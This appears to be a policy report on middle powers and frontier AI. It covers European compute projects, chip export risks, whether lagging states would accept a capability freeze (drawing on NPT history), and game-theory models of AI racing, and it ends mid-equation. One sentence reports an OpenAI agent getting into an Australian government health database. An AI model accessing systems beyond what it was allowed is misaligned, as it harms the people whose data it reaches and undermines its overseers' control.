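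EFAI is mainly a search for new research directions, as is Next Frontier AI, a €125 million competition run by SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation. The competition is meant to create at least three European laboratories that explore new types of model and more efficient training. Even if three winners split all the money equally, each would get only about €42 million. SPRIND expects them to raise much more from investors later.

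Noetra and the BMW project are industrial, so they could succeed without a frontier model if their own data make up for a weaker one. China is a stronger competitor than the United States in this field. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to figures that Brookings cites. The EU's envoy for industrial AI warns that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, and calls for faster certification, simpler rules and more investment (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The later deadline falls in May 2028, before most of the new European computing capacity is due to open.

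OpenEuroLLM and Cohere are the most useful fallbacks, because customers can run their models on local machines. A fallback can be weaker than frontier models, but it has to be ready before access to them stops. A tax office that had never tested its software with a second model would lose weeks switching to one.

The gigafactories could serve all of these purposes. Their use will depend on who buys the time.

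### Modular sovereignty and joint purchasing

Brookings proposes a way to combine such projects, which it calls modular sovereignty. The proposal assumes that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to models and applications. Under it, middle powers would decide at which layers dependence would be dangerous, build their own capacity there and accept foreign suppliers elsewhere. They would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, data centres and testing. Each country would keep control of its own applications, and companies could build on the shared base. If an American or Chinese open model were good enough and safe to adapt, the group would use it instead of paying to train its own.

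Under a Brookings proposal, countries and companies would get access to shared computing and intellectual property in return for their contributions. Major spending would require a supermajority vote, so no single member could block it. A few governments and companies would first invest in a joint project around Noetra, and others could join later.

This aim is more modest than a joint frontier model, but it isn't much cheaper. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, because the total includes energy, chip production and adapting factories. Brookings acknowledges that existing European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. A joint EU bond could raise more, but member states have not agreed to one.

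That shortage of investment money is an argument for joint purchasing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories for several years. Suppliers could borrow against these orders and learn from how their products are used. Japanese and Korean suppliers could compete for European orders, and European suppliers for theirs, which would give each of them a larger market. A country that left the group would lose this access, so the orders would also discourage members from leaving.

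Committing 0.5% of the EU's €2 trillion in annual public purchasing would be worth €10 billion a year, as much as the whole public contribution to the gigafactories. Most of that purchasing is for things like roads and medicines, so the commitment would take up a much larger share of spending on technology. If the group's products cost 20% more than foreign ones, €10 billion would buy what €8.3 billion buys now, and taxpayers would be paying a subsidy of about €1.7 billion a year. That might be a fair price for insurance against a cut-off, but not if the suppliers stopped improving because their customers could not leave.

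Trade law is another obstacle, because World Trade Organization rules on public purchasing limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings wants governments to use the rules' security exceptions, which would be easier to defend for a power grid than for office software. In June the Commission proposed a law that would add criteria other than price to public purchases of cloud services and AI, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many decisions.

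### If American chips stopped arriving

All the large clusters planned here depend on American chip designers. EFAI is partnering with AMD, and the Commission has signed letters of intent on chip supplies with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). Such letters could help Europe during a shortage but could not override an American export ban.

The table assumes that the United States stops new chip deliveries in early 2027, but that installed chips keep working and engineers can still maintain them. Projects that use machines already in place would do best under these conditions.

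| Project | Main aim | Likely effect of a halt in deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| EU frontier competition | Reaching the frontier | Training could go ahead on existing machines, but the gap would grow |
| Korean programme | Staying near the frontier | Finished models would keep running, and new ones would have to share existing chips |
| EFAI | New research directions | Work could start on public supercomputers |
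| Next Frontier AI | New research directions | The laboratories would compete for scarce rented chips |
| Noetra | Industrial AI | Japan would have to find other chips for any part of the cluster not yet delivered |
| Mistral | General and industrial models | Its current data centre would keep running but could not expand |
| OpenEuroLLM and Cohere | Models that customers can run locally | Users with their own copies and hardware would lose little at first |
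| Gigafactories | Computing for many users | Sites would have no chips to install |

If Europe could not import chips, EFAI would survive better than its small size suggests, because searching for new methods takes fewer chips than racing to train the largest model. It would still have to compete with hospitals, armed forces and companies for time on the same supercomputers. Replacements already on order would also be at risk. LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million European supercomputer due in 2027, will run entirely on AMD processors, according to Rißka in *LUMI AI Factory*.

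Brookings recommends supporting chip makers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and designing simpler chips for running trained models. Chips too slow to train a frontier model could still keep a hospital's diagnostic system or a factory's robots working. But Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to try to stop exports from a Japanese or Korean plant. Domestic chips would protect a country more reliably against a ban on Nvidia's products than against a government determined to cut off all of that country's AI.

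## Whether states behind the frontier want a freeze

A freeze is an agreement that halts or caps AI capability and leaves the existing order of states in place. Countries that cannot win the race may have reason to support one, and many of their leaders called for control of frontier AI in 2026. These countries would also lose something under a freeze, some much more than others.

### Arguments on both sides

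The argument for a freeze starts with the danger that AI poses to countries that did not build it. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia had no more say over that agent than any other foreign country.

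The argument also assumes that countries behind the frontier get little of the benefit. This is less certain, because Leicht and Ball think these countries can do well by adopting imported AI, which a freeze would stop from improving. Finally, a freeze would keep these countries from falling further behind. Brookings sees middle powers "at high risk of falling irretrievably behind", though a country that stays the same distance behind has less to fear.

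The argument against a freeze is that it would stop countries behind the frontier from catching up, but how far it would do so depends on the terms. If every country had to stay at its present level, the ranking would be permanent. Under a single cap for everyone, countries below the cap could still build up to it, although the leaders would keep their larger stock of chips and their experience.

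A lasting freeze would have to bind middle powers such as France and South Korea as well as the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits worldwide, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### Two invented countries

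The arguments can be combined in one comparison, measured in years of a country's GDP. Let *p* be the chance that continued development ends in catastrophe and *D* the country's loss if it does. If there is no catastrophe, the country has a chance *q* of catching up, which would be worth *G*. Staying behind would be worth *B*, which is negative if the harm of falling back outweighs the benefit of imported AI. A freeze costs the country *r*, the harm of a permanently lower rank, and may come with a side payment *s*, such as money or access to technology. The country prefers the freeze if

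*s* − *r* > (1 − *p*) × [*q* × *G* + (1 − *q*) × *B*] − *p* × *D*

Suppose Corland has good researchers, money and a 25% chance of catching up, while Mesia has no chance. For both, *p* is 5%, *D* is 20, *G* is 10, *B* is 0.5, *r* is 0.2 and there is no side payment. Continued competition is then worth about 1.7 to Corland (0.95 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0.5) − 1) and about −0.5 to Mesia (0.95 × 0.5 − 1).

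| | Corland | Mesia |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continued competition | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Value of a freeze | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Preference | Competition | Freeze |
| Risk of catastrophe above which it wants a freeze | 13.4% | 3.4% |
| Side payment needed to win it over | 1.9 years of GDP | None |

With these invented numbers, a country with even a 4% chance of catching up would refuse a freeze. A government that overrates its national AI company could therefore oppose a freeze that would benefit the country. Whether Mesia wants a freeze depends instead on imports. If staying behind were worth one year of GDP rather than half a year, Mesia would narrowly prefer competition too.

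Fear of catastrophe can lead both Corland and Mesia to want a freeze. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if states race, based on surveys of AI researchers, and at that level both countries would want a freeze. But the paper also describes a situation in which the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a narrow opportunity to overtake. The model covers only two superpowers, but Corland would face the same temptation to race.

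Caution also makes a gamble on winning less attractive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. If the value of power grew with its square root, for example, the guaranteed share would be worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble only 0.2. The two countries would have to agree before either knew who would win, because a winner would have no reason to share. Mesia would have little to offer in such a deal, since everyone already knows it will not win.

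### The bargain of 1968

The best historical test is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which tried to freeze the number of nuclear powers. Almost every state without the weapons eventually joined. The idea owed much to one of those states, Ireland, whose foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began promoting it at the UN in 1958. Ireland was the first country to sign the treaty, in 1968.

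Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to renounce the weapons and accept inspections. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed every member to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but it set no deadline. The world's stock of warheads grew from under 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and fell to around 12,000 only after the Cold War ended.

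India was in Corland's position. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India already had a reactor and a plant that could produce plutonium, and the head of its nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, said India could build a bomb within 18 months. Indian diplomats wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons while other countries gave up the right to make them. India also sought protection against China but got no guarantee it considered reliable.

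India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. After the later tests Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". This objection to unequal treatment is hard to separate from India's fear of China. Even a treaty with equal obligations would not have removed the Chinese bomb immediately, so fairness alone might not have persuaded India to sign. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty, which rewarded it for holding out.

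Israel and Pakistan never signed either, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s. Most countries with no realistic route to a bomb joined much earlier. This pattern fits the comparison between Corland and Mesia, although alliances and hostile neighbours also explain much of it.

Countries would find an AI freeze harder to accept than the NPT. Most lost little income by giving up nuclear weapons and became safer when their neighbours gave them up too, whereas a freeze could deny them AI that raises productivity across their economies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments willing to sign would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Its evidence is a 2023 statement by leading AI figures in the United States and China, but they signed as individuals, and neither government has accepted a freeze.

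### States that gave up nuclear weapons

| Country | What it gave up | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapons research, in the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home and expected American protection |
| South Korea | A secret programme, in the mid-1970s | American threats to withdraw support |
| Argentina and Brazil | The option of building weapons, in the early 1990s | Civilian government and inspections of each other's sites |
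| South Africa | Six finished bombs, by 1991 | The end of a regional war and of apartheid |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic warheads left by the Soviet Union, by 1996 | Security assurances, reactor fuel, money and Russia's control of the launch codes |

Security mattered more than peaceful nuclear technology in most of these cases. Japan and West Germany also signed the NPT while under American nuclear protection, and both first sought assurances that inspectors would not expose their companies' industrial secrets. AI developers would have similar worries about inspections.

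Russia, the United States and Britain pledged in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up the nuclear warheads on its territory. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have prevented the invasions, because Ukraine could not easily have used them. Still, a government considering an AI freeze would have good reason to ask what would happen if a stronger state broke its promise.

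In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty removes the inequality India complained about, because every member accepts the same ban. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has any NATO member, since the alliance relies on American nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined, which suggests that many states without a weapon are willing to ban it for everyone. States that depend on an ally's weapons are much less willing. Middle powers that rely on American AI for their defence might likewise refuse to join a freeze.

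### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have discussed the dangers of AI at international summits since 2023. As the meetings grew larger, their declarations put more emphasis on access and development.

| Summit | Governments that agreed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US, China and India, and the EU | AI could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together |
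| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Governments should work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the US or Britain | AI should be inclusive, and access to it more equal |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | More countries should share the benefits, through voluntary projects |

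None of these declarations required a government to limit the capability of its own country's models, and neither did two UN General Assembly resolutions in 2024. Over 120 countries sponsored an American text on safe AI, and over 140 sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, which was easier because they were not binding.

The main dispute at the UN has been about who takes part in decisions. In 2024 UN experts counted 118 countries that belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven that belonged to all of them, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. The General Assembly then created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to every member state. The day before their launch in September 2025, the United States strongly opposed all multilateral initiatives of this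 kind, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 countries approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

### The calls for control in late 2026

Concern about AI spread quickly after the attack on Hugging Face in July. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives a later UN count of 135 leaders.

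Many states behind the frontier wanted both stricter oversight and more AI of their own. President Macron called for independent checks on models but also said France would compete at the frontier, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Lula of Brazil attacked a race without ethical limits. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, focused on sharing AI's benefits and promised a global AI hub. Türkiye proposed a UN convention. Pakistan supported pacing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026), a concern similar to India's objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

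The American position was much clearer. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

The leaders of Norway and Finland also promoted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 21 September, Finland's president published a list of 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, though Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to let independent evaluators examine it, but they do not propose a cap or a freeze. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable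 verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

In 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The signatories included former heads of state and Nobel laureates, but no serving governments. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, repeated the demand in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to begin talks on managing the risks (allAfrica, 2026).

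### Rules for others and limits at home

Most of the countries that signed the September call have no frontier developer, so mandatory testing would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies. The signatures are therefore better evidence of support for rules on others than of willingness to accept limits at home. France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, which all have frontier ambitions or significant AI industries, were not on the list of 21 September, though other countries could still sign.

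Several signatories have continued to build up their own AI. Germany, the Netherlands and Finland helped launch EFAI in December, and the UAE is building its giant data centre campus. Norway agreed in November to work with Britain on computing power and defence, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A country can want to test dangerous models and also want better hospitals or drones without being hypocritical, but this build-up gives little reason to expect these governments to accept a general freeze.

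Governments have sometimes opposed limits that would affect their own companies or armed forces. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. They eventually accepted the rules. In December 2023 India was one of only four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the issue belonged in existing talks in Geneva.

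The clearest case of a middle-power developer accepting limits is still voluntary. Mistral signed the Paris Call in November 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits participants to common evaluation standards while promoting wider use of AI. A company can meet the commitments on shutdown and evaluation while building more capable models every year.

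Guterres does not think voluntary pauses will work if they are isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that states will restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* adds that, for leaders of middle-income countries, talk of a race makes caution look naive or defeatist.

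Voters may be more cautious than their governments. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were mainly concerned was 50% in Italy and 16% in South Korea. In Britain, 60% of respondents to a January 2025 YouGov poll favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans. The campaign group ControlAI, which supports such a ban, paid for that poll. Neither survey included a question about whether people would accept a permanently lower rank for their country, so they are better evidence of fear than of support for a freeze on equal or unequal terms.

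### What could make restraint acceptable

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how side payments can work. China and India at first refused to join because they feared paying for damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to safer chemicals. The executive committee that runs it has seven seats for richer countries and seven for poorer ones. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

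That deal combined access to technology, money and a say in decisions, so it's hard to tell which mattered most. It was also easier than an AI freeze would be, since a factory that switched to safer chemicals could keep making refrigerators, while a country that gave up training frontier models would have no equally good substitute.

So far, no country appears to have accepted a cap on its AI capability in return for side payments. The UAE gave up Chinese hardware to get American chips, which restricted its choice of supplier but made its AI more powerful. For now, most of the evidence on AI is about what governments want. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants supported human control of frontier models and proposed regional pools of chips for countries that lack computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*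 (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Finland's minister also linked control to sharing the benefits more evenly.

Small states also want help using the AI they receive. A Bahamian minister warned in September that access would mean little without the capacity to use it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Such a country would gain more from chips, training and electricity than from a licence for a model it cannot run. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported that several countries also want a larger role in writing the rules. Pakistan has backed China's initiative for global cooperation on AI while insisting on human control, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over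 AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

A seat in decisions would do most to win over a country that resents its lower rank but does not expect to catch up. If the seat removed *r* completely in the earlier example, Mesia would want a freeze at a 2.4% risk of catastrophe instead of 3.4%, while Corland's threshold would fall only from 13.4% to 12.6%. Shared chips or money could have a larger effect, but Corland would need a payment worth almost two years of its GDP unless it came to fear AI more or lost confidence in its chance of catching up. Mesia would need a much smaller payment, and chips already installed on its territory would be more convincing than a promise to share the benefits later.

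## Whether a third pole would speed up the race

If a coalition turned down a freeze and became a third pole, the United States and China might cut back on safety to stay ahead of it. Researchers have studied this pressure with game theory, but many models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical racers, though it notes that companies and smaller states may also take part. An older, simpler model allows any number of players.

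### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

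Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Ability matters more when μ is larger. By giving up all its safety, the weakest possible team can close the whole gap with the strongest if μ is 1, but only a quarter of it if μ is 4.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but only if the team wins, so it costs ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

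*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two more cases, one in which each team knows only its own ability and one in which every team knows everyone's. In the table, *K* is *e* × (*n* − 1) + 1, *x* is a team's own ability, and Δ is the gap in ability between the top two teams. Safety can't exceed 1, so the formula for risk changes once μ is large.

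| What teams know | Safety | Risk of disaster, low μ | Risk of disaster, high μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | μ/(*e* × *n*) | 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*), if μ < *e* × *n* | 0 |
| Their own ability | *x*/*K* | 1 − μ × *n*/((*n* + 1) × *K*), if μ < *K* | (*K*/μ)^*n*/(*n* + 1) |
| Everyone's ability | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − μ/(*e* × (*n* + 1)), if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e* × (*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e* × (*n* + 1) × μ^*n*) |

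Suppose enmity is 0.5, μ is 1, and teams know only their own ability. With two teams, *K* is 1.5, so a team with ability 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.4. With three teams, *K* is 2 and the same team chooses 0.3. Adding the third team also raises the winner's average ability from 0.67 to 0.75, which offsets part of the loss of safety, but the risk of disaster still rises from 55.6% to 62.5%.

| Teams | Nobody's ability known, μ = 1 | Own ability known, μ = 1 | All abilities known, μ = 1 | Own ability known, μ = 4 | All abilities known, μ = 4 |
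|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 62.5% | 53.1% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

The percentages depend on invented settings and are not forecasts. A third team raises the risk in four of the five columns. The exception is the column where ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams take risks there, and three teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

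But a real third pole would not get its ability at random. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader considers only its closest rival, so a newcomer in third place changes nothing. The race also already has more than two teams. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the view that the real contest is between companies based mostly in the United States. With μ at 1 and all abilities known, a third team adds about 11 percentage points of risk, but a sixth adds only about 4.5.

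### Close rivals and frustrated followers

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their two-state model, a state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88% chance if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners buys a bigger improvement in the odds.

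Secrecy can also make a race worse. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A third pole that boasted about its progress and hid the details could make Washington or Beijing hurry in the same way. But openness doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, when *m* is above about 6, states that know each other's abilities take more risk than states that don't, because close rivals know that they are close.

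*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. At any point, each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both.

Whether a narrow gap is safer depends on *e* × *w*, where *e* is again enmity and *w* is the chance that the laggard's best version ends the race when deployed. Under certain conditions, the results fall into three ranges:

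- If *e* × *w* is very low (at most twice the disaster risk of the cautious version), nobody takes a risk.
- In the middle range, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, because the laggard stays out until it catches up.
- If *e* × *w* is high, a gap is more dangerous. The laggard gambles on a version it barely understands, whereas after catching up it could get the same performance more safely.

Stafford and colleagues also ran the model with three states. Having one leader and two laggards was safest when enmity was low or the laggards were weak, and a three-way tie was safest when enmity was high and the laggards were capable. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard could be safest. So whether it is safer for a third competitor to stay behind or catch up depends on the level of enmity and how capable the laggards are.

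### A third pole level with the leaders

In the 2013 model, a newcomer raises the risk most when it matches the leader's ability. Suppose all abilities are known, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of its closest rival. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk. If a new rival comes within 0.15 of the leader, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, and at an exact tie safety falls to zero.

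That result comes from a model in which each team chooses only once and whoever is even slightly ahead wins the prize. AI developers can wait and choose again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which lets two companies adjust their speed at every moment, found that tied companies both pause if their AI is only a little beyond what safety research can handle, but race if it is far beyond that. A coalition that caught up early might therefore do less harm than one that caught up when the leaders' systems were already very dangerous.

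A third pole would also have to catch up first. Stafford and colleagues expect a hopelessly weak laggard to behave cautiously and to become more reckless as it gains ground. On that view, a project like Leicht's would be riskiest shortly before it succeeded, when governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and had nearly reached the frontier.

### A follower four months behind

A plan that sounds cheaper is to publish open models that stay a few months behind the best American ones. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a follower that stayed four months behind would put the Americans "on a clock". If a new American model could find dangerous software flaws, defenders would have four months to fix them before any criminal or hostile government could use a free model with the same skill.

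Publishing the model starts the clock, whoever does it. Chinese developers already publish models only a few months behind the best closed ones, so another open follower would change little unless the Chinese developers slowed down or stopped. A coalition that kept its model closed would not start the clock unless someone stole the model.

Free models would also reduce American companies' revenue, which is Leicht's other objection. That would leave the companies less to spend on the next model, but it would also reward them for releasing it sooner. Suppose a model earns 1 unit a month until a free version appears four months after its release, and 0.4 units a month after that. A company that releases a new model every twelve months would earn an average of 0.6 units a month, while one that releases a new model every six months would earn 0.8. Without free versions, both schedules would earn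 1 unit a month, so the company would gain nothing by releasing models sooner. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of training more often, which could cancel the gain.

The pressure a follower puts on the leader also depends on how the follower keeps up. Leicht distinguishes a follower that does all its own research, but more slowly, from one that studies and copies the leader's models. An independent follower would overtake a leader that paused for more than four months. A follower that relies on copying would soon have nothing left to copy, so the leader could pause with less fear of losing its place. But copying gives the leader a reason to keep its best models secret, which makes them harder for outsiders to test.

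A follower at this distance would be roughly level with the best Chinese developers, so the leader would have a second close pursuer. If the formula with luck is extended to three racers, a leader with a 73% chance of beating one pursuer has only a 58% chance of beating two equally good ones. When luck counts, a second pursuer therefore lowers the leader's chance of winning even if it never gets ahead of the first.

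### A third pole allied with a leader

None of these models includes alliances. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but the United States would worry much less about a European AI model than a Chinese one. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. An allied third pole would therefore give the United States little reason to cut corners on safety.

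China might see a third pole as a second opponent. If the third pole and the United States shared their research and pulled further ahead, China could give up or start to gamble. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable laggard that greatly fears losing will gamble, and Chinese developers are clearly capable. The same researchers considered whether middle powers should help a leader pull away or a laggard catch up. Either could make the world safer in some circumstances, but they thought reducing the enmity between the rivals might be more effective.

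Allies could also join the leader's project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together. This would avoid adding a competitor, and Armstrong and colleagues thought merging teams was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But it would not create a third pole, because the allies would still need American consent. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a looser bargain, in which a laggard agrees to stay out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

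Sharing AI models among allies makes theft easier, which the racing models also leave out. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival could close a large gap at little cost by stealing a model's parameters. Spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. If China stole a model from the least careful member of an alliance, the allies' spending on that model would have helped China catch up with them.

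### Would a third developer reduce the fear of domination?

Katzke and Futerman assume that states race mainly because they fear being at a rival's mercy. Ben Harack, who co-wrote the Oxford memo, hopes that middle powers could be "a strong third voice" if the United States and China drift into a new Cold War, according to the University of Oxford. If three powers had frontier AI, each might worry less that one of the others would end up controlling everything.

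In the 2013 model, less fear means lower enmity. With two teams, a μ of 1, an enmity of 1 and all abilities known, the risk of disaster is 66.7%. Adding a third team raises it to 75%. To bring the risk back to 66.7%, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity by about a quarter, to 0.75. That is conceivable if a lead in AI brings wealth and influence that others can still resist, but if the winner gets permanent control, a third team only adds another competitor that could end up ruling the rest.

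Another developer also makes it harder to trust everyone to hold back. In an example by Katzke and Futerman, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. With two rivals who decide independently, and the same payoffs if at least one of them races, the chance would have to be more than one in three for each rival.

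### Would a safer design spread?

Abecassis and colleagues hope that responsible development would draw researchers to a partnership. Companies might then have to improve their own practices to keep their staff, which the memo calls a "race-to-the-top". This could work while a few people are hard to replace, but it would become less effective as AI agents take over more of the research.

The partnership could also show that a safer design works and give it away. None of the racing models above includes shared safety research, but it is easy to add to the simplest version of the 2013 model. Suppose a free technique adds 0.2 to every team's safety without slowing anyone down. With three teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, teams that don't know anyone's ability would choose a safety of 0.67 without the technique. With it, they cut their own precautions by 0.2, go faster and end up at 0.67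 again. The technique would reduce the risk only if it added more than 0.67 by itself.

Stafford and colleagues found something similar in an example with low enmity, where the laggard holds back when its most powerful version has more than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Below that, everyone deploys the most powerful version they have. A modest safety improvement that brings the risk just under 17% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

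Real companies may not use up every safety gain in this way, since customers and regulators also want reliable AI. A working example would help regulators most, because they could require the design without relying on the partnership's claim that it was practical. But the partnership would first have to find such a design.

### Would it take talent and chips from the leaders?

Nvidia already struggles to meet demand, so in the short run many of the chips for the project Leicht describes would otherwise go to American companies, as would most of its engineers.

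The delay would probably be small. If a leader's compute doubles every nine months, having 10% less of it sets the leader back by about six weeks, and having 25% less by just under four months. The delay would be shorter if Nvidia made more chips in response to the extra demand.

The new developer would itself use the chips to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. A leader set back by six weeks could also make up the time by cutting six weeks from the testing of its next model.

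## Whether a third pole would make arms control harder

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would have to set the limits, check that both sides kept to them, punish cheating and decide which other countries could join later. A third pole would complicate each step, though it could also make cheating riskier.

### The parity problem

Two rivals can both accept equal limits, because each then matches the only opponent it fears. Three rivals cannot all get that reassurance if any two of them might combine. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths that an agreement permits, and suppose each party wants at least as much as the other two together:

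*a* ≥ *b* + *c*, *b* ≥ *a* + *c*, *c* ≥ *a* + *b*

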